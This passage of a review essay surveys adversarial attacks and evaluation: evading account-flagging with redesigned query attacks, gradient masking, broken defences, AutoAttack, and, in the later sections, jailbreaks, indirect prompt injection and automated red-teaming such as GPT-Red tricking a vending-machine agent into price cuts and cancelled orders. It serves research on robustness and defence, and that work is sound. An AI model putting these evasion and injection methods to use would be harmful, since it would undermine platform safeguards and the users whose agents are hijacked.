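Attacks redesigned on this principle drew 1.5 to 7.3 times fewer flags. The redesigned RayS cut flags by a little over half but made two to three times as many queries. The ℓ2 attacks needed at least 350 times as many queries, which Debenedetti and colleagues think is likely impractical.

They also tested RayS on a commercial detector of adult images, using 200 images from ImageNet. The original attack needed 225 queries, of which 172 were flagged, and the redesigned one needed 311, of which 79 were flagged. At seven flags per account, a threshold taken from Meta's published rules, the original attack would use up 25 accounts and the redesigned one 12. These account figures are hypothetical because the detector did not penalise flags. The changes to the images were also visible, at 32/255, which is four times the usual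 CIFAR-10 budget.

Unflagged queries also use up accounts or time. Salmani, Abdollahpoorrostam and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2025), in *Rewriting the Budget*, point out that some redesigned attacks make about a million unflagged queries for every 100 flagged ones. If an account allows ten violations and 2,400 posts a day, and the attacker opens a new account whenever one reaches its daily limit, the flagged queries use up 10 accounts and the unflagged ones about 400. An attacker could instead spread the million posts over ten accounts and finish in about six weeks. Salmani and colleagues let the attacker set how much a flagged query counts relative to an unflagged one, and their attacks reduce the weighted total by up to 40% in some settings.

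*Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024) objects that a few hundred flagged queries are enough to alert a defender. This is plausible for a small service with staff who review alerts, but less so for a platform that removes large numbers of posts every day.

### What secrecy is worth

A query-free transfer attack avoids nearly all of these obstacles. It never uses the target's scores, so hiding or distorting them has no effect. Its single submission is within any usable rate limit, has no earlier near-duplicate to match, and draws a flag only if it fails. The defences become somewhat more effective if the attacker submits many versions of one image or trains the surrogate on the target's replies. Debenedetti and colleagues note that this training would also require labels for bad samples, each of which would draw a flag.

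Operators therefore need a separate defence against transfer attacks, as the 2019 paper on stateful detection acknowledged. Li and colleagues suggest adversarial training and call it effective. This now looks too optimistic for large changes to the input, because they transfer well between adversarially trained models.

Secrecy makes attacks take more effort, but it removes no adversarial examples and loses most of its value if the weights leak or someone finds a good surrogate. The extra effort can still determine whether an attack is worth making. At 79 flags per image and seven flags per account, an attacker needs 12 accounts to get one image past a filter and about 11,300 to get a thousand past it. With a surrogate that transfers well, the attacker could reuse it for all thousand images and might need hardly any accounts.

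## How robustness is tested and why published results mislead

A service that distorts its scores makes adversarial examples harder to find without removing them. A defended model can also hide them from an attacker who knows every parameter. This often misleads the model's developers, who run a white-box attack, see it fail, and report the failure as robust accuracy.

### Gradient masking and the black-box test for it

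Gradient masking makes a model's gradients useless for finding adversarial examples, although the examples still exist. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) describes three ways a defence can cause it. A step in the computation may have no usable gradient. The model may behave randomly, so that each gradient reflects only one random draw. Or the computation may be so long that the gradient vanishes or explodes during backpropagation.

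Thermometer encoding, a 2018 defence, is an example of the first. It compares each colour value with a series of thresholds and replaces it with a row of digits, with a 1 for each threshold the value exceeds and a 0 for each of the others. With ten thresholds from 0.1 to 1, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Raising the value to 0.69 leaves the code unchanged, but raising it to 0.71 flips a digit. The slope is zero between thresholds and undefined at them, so backpropagation gives no useful gradient. The paper that proposed the defence introduced a white-box attack designed to get around this, combined the encoding with adversarial training, and reported 80% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of about 8/255.

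Their own paper contained evidence against that figure, because adversarial examples transferred from another model reduced accuracy to 67%. A white-box attacker could have run the same transfer attack, so a white-box attack that reduces accuracy less than a black-box one is weak. Athalye and colleagues built a stronger attack that replaced the staircase with a smooth ramp only when computing gradients, a technique they call backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). It reduced accuracy to 30%. Adversarial training without the encoding gave about 50%, so the encoding had made the model less robust, probably because the model had been trained against a weak attack.

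The comparison with black-box attacks is one of five warning signs that they list:

- A single-step attack does better than an iterative one.
- A black-box attack does better than a white-box one.
- An attack with an unlimited budget fails on some images.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples that gradient attacks miss.
- A larger budget does not raise the attack's success rate.

Any of these signs is good evidence that the test was inadequate, but their absence proves little, since a black-box attack may fail because it too is weak. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) object that researchers had begun to treat the list as a sufficient test. Athalye and colleagues had themselves warned that the signs might not cover every case.

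Masking also occurs in models not designed to obstruct attacks. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) found zero gradients in ordinary classifiers trained on ballot images. These models were often so confident that their two output probabilities were exactly 1 and 0, which left the attack no gradient to follow. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) found strong masking even in fully differentiable models, so checking that every part of a model is differentiable does not rule out masking.

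The black-box test still separates good defences from bad ones. *Keep It Real* (2025) studied defences that compress and reconstruct an image before classifying it. One held up against attacks that used its gradients but collapsed under black-box attack. Two others, which produce more realistic reconstructions, lost only a little accuracy under adaptive attacks. White-box PGD was the strongest attack on these two or close to it, as expected when gradients are useful to the attacker.

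### Defences that failed a second test

Most of the evidence that published results mislead comes from researchers who attacked other people's defences. In 2017 Carlini and Wagner defeated ten methods for detecting adversarial examples, using loss functions designed to fool the detector as well as the classifier. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from a single 2018 conference, all of which claimed white-box robustness without a proof. Seven relied on masked gradients, and the team defeated six of these completely and one partly while keeping to the attack limits in the original papers. The two they could not discredit were both forms of adversarial training. In 2020 Tramèr and co-authors circumvented 13 more defences, even though the people who built those defences had already tried adaptive attacks.

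*AutoAdvExBench*, a preprint by Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025), counted more than 30 peer-reviewed defences that later analysis had shown to be ineffective by March 2025. This count doesn't give a failure rate, because researchers choose which defences to attack and have little reason to write up the ones that withstand attack. The 2018 study comes closest to a rate because it covered nearly all the eligible papers at one conference. However, it covered only nine papers, and one of the seven failures was a detection method that its authors did not present as a defence.

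More recent re-evaluations have found the same faults. A 2024 defence called "Ensemble everything everywhere" adds noise to copies of an image at several resolutions and combines predictions from several layers of the network. It had good accuracy on clean images, needed no adversarial training, and did well under AutoAttack. In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) trained it with the official code and attacked 100 images from each dataset at 8/255. Each of the three attacks listed below PGD adds something to the one above it.

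| Attack | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| Built on a copy that takes a plain average of the layers | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| Gradients averaged over the random noise | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| More steps, more averaging and a different loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |
| Better of this and a second adaptive attack, image by image | 10.9% | 13.6% |

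The largest single gain on CIFAR-10 came from replacing the defence's unusual rule for combining layers, which was masking the gradients. None of the techniques was new. Zhang and colleagues conclude that breaking a defence now mainly takes thorough use of known methods, and that the weakness lies in how authors test their own work. The defence paper also reports somewhat higher figures for larger models, but these were not released, so nobody else has been able to test them.

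A simple check would have pointed to a problem earlier. Zimmermann and co-authors proposed retraining a model's last layer so that every input is certain to have an adversarial example nearby, then running the attack on that modified model. An adequate attack should find nearly all of these examples, but the attack in the defence's original evaluation found 60%.

Attackers also make mistakes. The first version of the re-evaluation exceeded the budget because each stage of the attack measured its change from the previous stage's output instead of the original image. The resulting changes were up to ten times too large. One of the defence's authors found the bug. For the corrected version, Zhang and colleagues saved the altered images and checked them with a separate program, a precaution that takes little effort for any attack paper.

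Diffusion purification has failed in a similar way. This defence adds noise to an image, removes it with a diffusion model, and classifies the result. In *DiffBreak* (2024, revised February 2026), Kassis, Hengartner and Yu found errors in every earlier implementation of the gradients. In one, rounding made the backward pass visit slightly different time steps from the forward pass. They report that robust accuracy fell below 17.19% with correct gradients and repeated trials, and to about zero under a further attack using smooth, low-frequency changes. Their results don't apply to the certified defence described earlier, which combines denoising with randomised smoothing.

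The repeated trials matter because the defence is random. If the model mislabels a certain altered image one time in ten, a test that submits the image once will usually count it as safe, but an attacker who can submit it ten times has a 65% chance of success (1 − 0.9¹⁰). *DiffHammer* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2024) had already pointed out this risk, although Kassis and colleagues found that its code had faulty gradients too. Kassis and colleagues call single-trial testing statistically invalid, which goes slightly too far, because averaged over many images it does estimate how often an attacker with one attempt would succeed. It is the wrong measure for a spam filter or any other system that lets people keep trying.

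In October 2026, *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* reported the same problem in defences against model inversion, a privacy attack that reconstructs training images. Simple changes to the attack let it recover substantially more private information from most of the defences. Two evaluators could also give the same reconstructed images very different privacy scores.

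### AutoAttack, RobustBench and the limits of a fixed test

If every research group chooses its own attack, a high score may mean only that the attack was badly configured. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) describes robust accuracy as particularly sensitive to the attack's settings and implementation. Croce and Hein's AutoAttack addresses this with a fixed set of four attacks that need no tuning:

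- APGD-CE, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size and uses cross-entropy as the loss
- APGD-DLR, the same method with a loss that an overconfident model is less able to flatten
- FAB, which looks for the smallest change that alters the label
- Square Attack, the random search described earlier, which needs no gradients and so provides a built-in check for masking.

An image counts as robust only if the model classifies it correctly under all four attacks. Suppose a model classifies 100 test images correctly. One attack causes it to misclassify 40 of them and another causes it to misclassify 35, but 20 images are in both groups, so the two attacks together succeed on 40 + 35 − 20 = 55 images and robust accuracy is 45%. The stronger attack alone would give 60%, and averaging the two would give 62.5%. Both figures overstate robustness because an attacker can try a second method when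 the first one fails.

Put as a formula, with C(x, a) equal to 1 if the model is still right about image x after attack a, and 0 otherwise:

robust accuracy = average over images x of [ minimum over attacks a of C(x, a) ]

Adding an attack can only lower a model's measured robust accuracy or leave it unchanged, so any published figure is an upper limit on the true one, apart from sampling error. Talluri (2026) reports in *Auto-ART* that Croce and Hein retested more than 50 defended models with AutoAttack and got a lower figure than the original in all but one case, often by more than ten percentage points.

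RobustBench turned this procedure into a leaderboard whose entries can be compared directly, unlike figures from separate papers. But a fixed set of attacks is not adaptive. AutoAttack's designers chose its four attacks without knowing what later defences would look like, and a defence's developers can run it repeatedly while they make adjustments. "Ensemble everything everywhere" kept 61.8% accuracy under AutoAttack even though Square Attack is one of the four, so the built-in check can miss masking as well. Randomness alone does not explain this, since *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* found AutoAttack very effective against ensembles that choose a model at random.

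RobustBench's top scores are more reliable than this failure might suggest, because they come from adversarial training, the one empirical defence that has survived repeated re-evaluation. Talluri still cites two reasons for caution: a 2025 study found that the training method TRADES masks gradients under some combinations of settings, and another attack was more effective than AutoAttack against 16 of 20 defended models. Certificates also need checking, since the SoundnessBench benchmark exposed bugs in three established verifiers.

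Testing against a single norm is another limitation. Talluri also describes MultiRobustBench, which tested 16 models against nine kinds of attack at 20 strengths each. When the attacker could choose the worst attack for each model, accuracy fell below random guessing. How alarming this is depends on how strong the strongest attacks were, because a large enough change can make any image unrecognisable. Talluri, an independent researcher, uses these results to promote his own testing software, which he says was right in 92% of the cases it flagged as masked. That figure doesn't count the masked models that the software missed, whose results would still mislead people.

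### What a fair comparison of black-box attacks must report

Black-box attacks have no equivalent of AutoAttack's single score, because the result depends on what the attacker can see and how many queries they can send. BlackboxBench, RobustBlack and the comparison of transfer attacks by Wang, Ge and co-authors each run many attacks under shared conditions, but those conditions can differ from one benchmark to another.

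Athalye and colleagues recommend listing what the attacker knows instead of relying on words such as "grey-box". Their list covers the architecture, the weights, the training method and data, any randomness, and whether the attacker can query the model and what it returns. To compare query attacks fairly, researchers also have to state the goal, the norm and the budget, and give the success rate at several query limits. They have to state any surrogate models each attack uses as well, since Suya and co-authors showed experimentally that giving surrogates to only one attack can reverse a ranking.

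Average query counts can mislead when they leave out failed attempts. *Efficient Adversarial Malware Defense via Trust-Based Raw Override and Confidence-Adaptive Bit-Depth Reduction* (2025) reports both average and maximum queries, which is better than many papers do. Square Attack succeeded 24.3% of the time, with an average of 2,847 queries and a limit of 5,000. If the 75.7% of attempts that failed had each used all 5,000 queries, the average over all attempts would be at least 3,785, so the published average must leave them out unless they stopped early. Counting them at 5,000 queries each gives about 18,400 queries per success. For HopSkipJumpAttack, with a limit of 3,000, the same calculation turns an average of 1,923 into about 15,000.

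The malware paper takes the similar success rates of its black-box and gradient attacks as a sign of genuine robustness. However, its strongest attack, which used BPDA and averaged over randomness, was limited to 50 steps and still succeeded 31.5% of the time. Athalye and colleagues used between 100 and 10,000 steps and say that an evaluation should not artificially limit the attacker's computation. A model is not more robust just because an attack takes ten seconds instead of one. Query limits are different because an operator can enforce them, but testing under them measures the protection around the model rather than the model itself.

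### AI agents as testers

Adaptive evaluation takes expert time, which is one reason many authors do it badly. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language-model agents could do the work. It contains 51 implementations of published image defences and 24 simplified versions written as exercises. An agent counts as breaking a defence if it cuts the defended model's accuracy to less than half of its accuracy on clean images.

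| Agent | Exercises broken | Published defences broken |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75% | 13% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79% | 30% |
| Best combination of agents | 87% | 37% |

The two Claude models were nearly equal on the exercises but far apart on real research code, so the exercises are a poor guide to practical ability. Much stronger models have appeared since these mid-2025 results, which are better read as a minimum than as an estimate of what agents can do now.

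While building the benchmark, the researchers found 211 suitably varied defence papers with public code, but could get the code for only 46 of them to run, mostly because of outdated software and missing instructions. People outside the original teams would therefore struggle to check the other papers, though the researchers stress that this does not make those papers wrong.

The 2026 successors mostly deal with language models. *Claudini* (2026) reports that an AI research agent discovered white-box attacks that outperformed more than 30 existing methods, and proposes such attacks as the minimum test for any new defence. *AutoDojo* (2026) automated adaptive attacks on ten defences against instructions hidden in the text that an agent reads. Five had almost completely stopped fixed attacks on one agent, but the adaptive attacks got through four of those five. Automated testing makes a weak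 evaluation harder to excuse, but a defence that passes has still been tested against only a finite set of attacks.

### Measuring robustness together with everything else

Testing with better attacks would still not produce a single ranking of defences. Vassilev and colleagues want accuracy, robustness and other attributes measured together, since improving one often makes another worse. Their taxonomy illustrates this with Pareto optimality, where a defence is optimal if no alternative is at least as good on every attribute and better on at least one.

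The two leading CIFAR-10 models described earlier are an example. A ranking by robust accuracy alone places RobustBench's best model above the vision transformer by Wu, Song and co-authors. RobustBench's model leads by 0.3 points on that measure, or about 30 of the 10,000 test images, but trails by 2.2 points on clean images.

Which model is better depends on how often attacks happen. If a share q of all inputs are attacks at this budget, overall accuracy is (1 − q) times clean accuracy plus q times robust accuracy. The two models tie when 2.2 × (1 − q) = 0.3 × q, or q = 0.88, so the transformer makes fewer errors overall unless more than 88% of inputs are attacks. If an error under attack does ten times as much harm as an ordinary one, the threshold falls to about 42%. Both q and the relative harm depend on the application, so the better model can't be determined from a leaderboard alone.

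The more attributes defences are compared on, the more of them are Pareto optimal. If 20 defences had unrelated scores, an average of 3.6 would be Pareto optimal on two attributes and 7.3 on three. The number is higher when attributes conflict, as clean and robust accuracy often do.

Ranking defences without considering every relevant attribute makes the ranking look clearer than it is. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) finds that most security evaluations of agents report how many attacks a defence stops but not how often it blocks legitimate behaviour. A defence that stopped 95% of attacks would rank first in many comparisons, but few operators could use it if it also blocked 40% of legitimate actions.

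## How far these problems carry over to language models

An image classifier picks one label from a fixed list, so anyone who knows the right answer can tell when an attack has worked. Language models write free text in reply to almost any request, and many can also run code or send messages. *Position* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) argues that these differences make adversarial problems harder to define, solve and evaluate, and that another decade of research may produce no meaningful progress. The team includes Carlini and Tramèr, who broke many of the image defences described earlier.

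### Jailbreaks and prompt injection

Vassilev and colleagues sort attacks on generative AI partly by goal. To the three goals they list for predictive AI, they add misuse, in which an attacker gets the system to produce something its owner has forbidden. The taxonomy has three broad classes of attack:

- Supply-chain attacks poison the training data or the model before anyone uses it.
- Direct prompting attacks come from the system's own user. A jailbreak is a direct prompting attack meant to get round restrictions on what the model may produce.
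- Indirect prompt injection comes from a third party, who plants instructions in a web page, email or file that the model later reads.

Prompt injection can also be direct, when a user's text overrides the application developer's instructions. The user is the attacker in a jailbreak but often the victim in an indirect injection. Both attacks reach a trained model through its inputs, so they most closely resemble evasion.

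| | Evasion of an image classifier | Jailbreak | Indirect prompt injection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | A wrong label | A harmful reply, with no agreed definition of harm | An unauthorised action, which a test can often check |
| Limit on the input | A perturbation budget | None | None on the wording, but the attacker controls only part of what the model reads |
| Input values | Nearly continuous | Discrete | Discrete |
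| Cost of a defence | Lower clean accuracy | Refusals of honest requests | Failure at the user's task |
| Usual target | A fixed set of weights | Often a closed service that changes | Often a closed service that changes |

### No agreed measure of harm and no limit on inputs

Image researchers need a perturbation budget, ε, to limit how much an attack can change an image, because the correct label depends on the image. If someone replaces a photograph of a cat with one of a dog, "dog" is the right answer, so an attack counts only if the picture still shows a cat. In contrast, a language model's rule against helping people build weapons applies to every prompt, so the attacker has no original input to stay close to. Rando and colleagues conclude that jailbreaks have no meaningful equivalent of ε. Researchers therefore lack a common scale for jailbreaks like robust accuracy at ε = 8/255 for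 images.

Researchers still have to rule out some prompts. If a user supplies a harmful text and asks the model to repeat it, the output is harmful but the user has learned nothing. In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) rejected such attacks when they trained an automated attacker at OpenAI, along with any that didn't resemble a plausible conversation. Such rules make results comparable within one project, but another team may set different rules.

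Attackers may also alter the model, by training it further or removing some of its weights. There is little reason to study this for image classifiers, since anyone can retrain one to make mistakes. But it is a serious threat to language models with public weights, because an attacker who wants one dangerous answer doesn't care what retraining does to the model's other abilities.

Harm has no formal definition, and people without expert knowledge struggle to tell whether dangerous instructions would work. This part of the argument is much weaker for prompt injection, because a test can check whether an agent sent an email that its user never asked for. Rando and colleagues acknowledge this, but their summary table still lists defining success as a difficulty for prompt injection.

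### Why gradients help less with text

Gradient attacks on images rely on small steps. When a colour value goes from 120 to 121, the slope of the loss gives a good estimate of how much the loss will change. Language models read text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and convert each token into a list of numbers. An attacker who has the weights can compute slopes for those numbers, but a small step along the slopes almost always ends at numbers that belong to no token. The attacker has to jump to a real token, and the slope gives a poor estimate of the effect of such a large change.

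This means the search takes many queries. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) reports that one well-known method takes 500 steps with 512 queries each, or 256,000 queries, to optimise just 20 tokens. The attacker also needs an objective to maximise. No loss function measures harm, so automated attacks often use a rough proxy for compliance, and a reply can score well on the proxy without being useful to the attacker.

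Weak attacks also make it harder to build good defences. Adversarial training works on images because every training step includes a strong attack, and certified defences work because the perturbation budget limits the changes they have to account for. According to Rando and colleagues, developers of language models train on known attacks, perturb the model's internal values during training, add separate models as filters, or randomly alter the input. None of these methods gives security that anyone can analyse formally.

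Nasr and colleagues tested 12 such defences against adaptive attacks, which succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. The original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for the majority of these defences. MetaSecAlign, which trains a model on examples of injections, let through 2% of a fixed set of attacks and 96% of the adaptive ones. For two defences that mark or repeat trusted text in the prompt, the success rate rose from as little as 1% to above 95%. The attackers had plenty of computing power, so these results show that the defences can fail but not how much effort an attacker needs. Carlini and Tramèr also worked on this study, so it isn't independent confirmation of the argument in *Position*.

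### Judging replies from a changing model

Researchers usually use another language model to judge which replies are harmful. Many of these judges count any reply that isn't a refusal as a successful attack, even if the reply is harmless. Adversarial inputs can also fool the judge. The method unfairly favours defences that filter replies with a model similar to the judge, because the filter blocks the same replies that the judge would have flagged. Such a defence gets a nearly perfect score, while harmful replies that both models miss go uncounted. Nasr and colleagues checked their successful attacks by hand, which removes false successes but doesn't find successful attacks that the judge missed.

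It is also hard to measure how much a defence degrades normal performance, because no single test set can summarise that performance for a general-purpose system the way clean accuracy does for a classifier.

Progress is also harder to measure on closed models. Image researchers can rerun an attack years later on the same saved weights, but many leading language models are available only as services that their developers update without notice. If an attack works in March but fails in April, the model may have become more robust, or the developer may have blocked that one prompt. Outsiders can't tell which, so they can't use the change as evidence of progress.

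### Black-box access to a whole system

A black-box attacker on an image benchmark queries one model, but a commercial chatbot may pass each request through an input filter, the model and an output filter. A refusal could come from any of them. The attacker then has to find an input that gets past them all, without knowing how many there are.

Nasr and colleagues distinguish two kinds of black-box access, which correspond to score-based and decision-based attacks on classifiers. In one, the service returns scores for possible tokens along with its output. In the other, it returns only the finished text. Vassilev and colleagues add that services differ in how much control they give users over text generation.

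Filters can also leak information. When Nasr and colleagues attacked four prompt-injection detectors, their search received each detector's confidence score and verdict. It succeeded more than 90% of the time against three of them and 71% against the fourth. An outsider might see neither signal on a live service, so these rates apply to a well-informed attacker. They also report that combining several filters did not stop their attacks, though they still recommend filters for blocking unsophisticated ones.

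Someone who plants an indirect injection may never see a reply and, like a transfer attacker, would then have to practise on something else. Wallace and colleagues tested this kind of attack on a vending machine in OpenAI's office that a language-model agent ran as a small business. GPT-Red, the automated attacker, received a description of the system and a simulation to practise on. It then attacked the real machine and achieved all three of its goals: cutting the price of an expensive item to $0.50, getting the agent to order an item worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50, and cancelling another customer's order.

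The simulation served as a surrogate, probably a better one than most outsiders could build. As with images, transfer is not guaranteed. An early version of GPT-Red trained against nine models, and the attacks it found on one did not always work on the others.

Feedback also helps attackers, as it does with images. In another test, an attacker that revised its text after each reply succeeded more often than one that made independent attempts with the same number of queries.

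### Do people still find better attacks?

For images, a short program finds better attacks than any person could. Rando and colleagues say that people do better than programs at attacking language models, and cite a 2024 study. Nasr and colleagues found the same in 2025, in a competition with more than 500 participants. On a selected subset of scenarios and defences, automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human participants collectively succeeded every time. A scenario counted as broken if any participant found a way through, so the result doesn't show that a typical participant did better than the program.

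The July 2026 results from Wallace and colleagues suggest the opposite for indirect prompt injection. They trained GPT-Red by self-play, in which an attacker and several defending models learn at the same time. The attacker earns a reward for a valid attack that works, and the defenders earn one for resisting it and finishing their original task. To compare models with people, the researchers took scenarios from a public competition held in late 2025 and replaced the human-written attacks with new ones that models wrote against GPT-5.1. Without access to the target, GPT-5.5 did about as well as people on average. It did better when it could query the target, and GPT-Red did better still.

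People are therefore no longer reliably the best attackers, at least in scenarios that someone has already laid out. Wallace and colleagues caution that people may still find kinds of attack that GPT-Red wouldn't. The result comes from the developer and covers one dataset, with an older model as the target. It compares average success rates, so it doesn't contradict the 2025 finding that a large group of people can break things that a program can't. The comparison also left out jailbreaks, on which GPT-Red had less training, so the question remains open for them.

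### How strong is the evidence of progress?

Rando and colleagues discuss several objections to their argument, including that the problems look harder only because researchers have moved from toy versions to real security. Researchers could have limited jailbreaks to additions of a fixed length, for example, much as ε limits changes to images. Rando and colleagues agree that attacks on loosely defined problems are worth demonstrating when the potential harm is clear, but they recommend smaller problems with exact definitions for scientific work. They admit that even these may be hard to solve, since a decade of research has not solved the exactly defined problem for images.

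Others argue that jailbreaks should be easier to prevent than image attacks, because a classifier has to answer "guacamole" for some pictures and not for others, while a language model only has to withhold certain information from everyone. But that requirement is hard to define or test, because the same information can take many forms, including a series of answers that are each harmless.

A third objection is that several imperfect safeguards may together be good enough. Rando and colleagues accept that layered systems have clearly helped to protect users, but give no figures and worry that such systems are too opaque for outsiders to test. How much a layer adds depends on whether it fails on the same attacks as the others. Suppose a model resists 90% of attacks and a filter catches 90%. If their failures are independent, 1% of attacks get past both, but if they fail on the same attacks,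 10% get through and the filter adds nothing. Vassilev and colleagues warn that filters may share failures with the models they monitor.

The best measured evidence against the pessimistic view comes from training the model itself. GPT-5.6, which OpenAI trained partly on attacks from GPT-Red, resisted 95.9% of attacks in one especially difficult category of direct injection, compared with 5.2% for GPT-5.1. When GPT-Red could query GPT-5.6 and attacked it in the competition's scenarios, fewer than 4% of attempts succeeded. That test left out OpenAI's other safeguards, so it does not measure how much they would add.

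In smaller experiments, defenders trained alongside a learning attacker became more robust than those trained against a fixed one. Adversarial training on images had the same result. Rando and colleagues were therefore too pessimistic about prompt injection, where success is easy to check and defenders can now train against a strong automated attacker.

The results are weaker evidence about the worst case. GPT-5.6 had trained on attacks from the same attacker that tested it. It also resisted every human-written attack from the 2025 competition, but those attacks were fixed in advance, and Nasr and colleagues had shown how misleading such tests can be. On the strongest attacks and the kinds of task held back from training, its robustness ranged from just over 50% to 89%, although some grading errors make a perfect score impossible. Even a 4% success rate could be enough for an attacker who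 plants an injection where 1,000 agents will read it, since about 40 might follow it.

Rando and colleagues anticipated this kind of evidence when they distinguished average-case progress from worst-case security, which they say has "barely improved". The new results strongly support the claim of average-case progress but do little to refute the one about worst-case security.

### What theory rules out

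For images, a certificate can prove that no attack exists within a given radius. Vassilev and colleagues cite less encouraging theoretical results for generative models. One is that no model-based detector can prevent every impermissible output. Another is that if a model has any probability of behaving in an unwanted way, some prompt will trigger that behaviour. Training that makes the behaviour rarer without eliminating it therefore leaves the model open to attack.

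The second result shows only that the prompt exists, not that an attacker could find it in a reasonable time. Vassilev and colleagues therefore still recommend testing before release, because it can block many routes of attack and make an attack too difficult for some attackers.

### Separating instructions from retrieved content

An agent repeatedly reads, plans, calls a tool and reads the result, which may contain text written by a stranger. Tekeste and colleagues trace indirect prompt injection to how language models process all their input together. The owner's instructions, the user's request and a retrieved web page arrive as one sequence of tokens, and nothing in the model's architecture gives one part authority over another.

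Vassilev and colleagues compare prompt injection to SQL injection, a decades-old attack in which text typed into a form runs as a database command. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the data separately, but there is no equally reliable method for language models. Tekeste and colleagues list separating user instructions from untrusted retrieved content first among their open problems for agents.

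Developers currently try to teach models the separation by training them to rank their inputs, so that the owner's instructions outrank the user's and text from a tool has the lowest priority. GPT-5.6 shows that training can achieve a lot, but a learned ranking can fail on unfamiliar text, and long tasks give it many chances to fail. An agent that resisted 99% of injections would resist all of 50 injections only about 60% of the time, assuming independent failures.

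The next problem on the list is stopping an attack from spreading along a chain of reasoning, where one corrupted step can influence all later ones. Existing certificates do not extend to multi-step tasks. Groups of agents also need formal rules about which agents to trust, because a compromised agent can pass on harmful instructions in ordinary language without violating any protocol. Tekeste and colleagues also want governance requirements that technical safeguards can enforce, since it is often unclear who is accountable when an agent acts on its own.

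System designers can limit the damage without solving any of these problems. Vassilev and colleagues suggest that designers assume some injections will succeed, and either divide the work among models with different permissions or give a model access to untrusted sources only through narrow interfaces. If the model that reads incoming email cannot send anything, an injected instruction cannot make it forward the user's files, but the model also cannot reply to the email. Tekeste and colleagues describe a similar trade-off between safety and capability when developers confine an agent's tools to a restricted environment.
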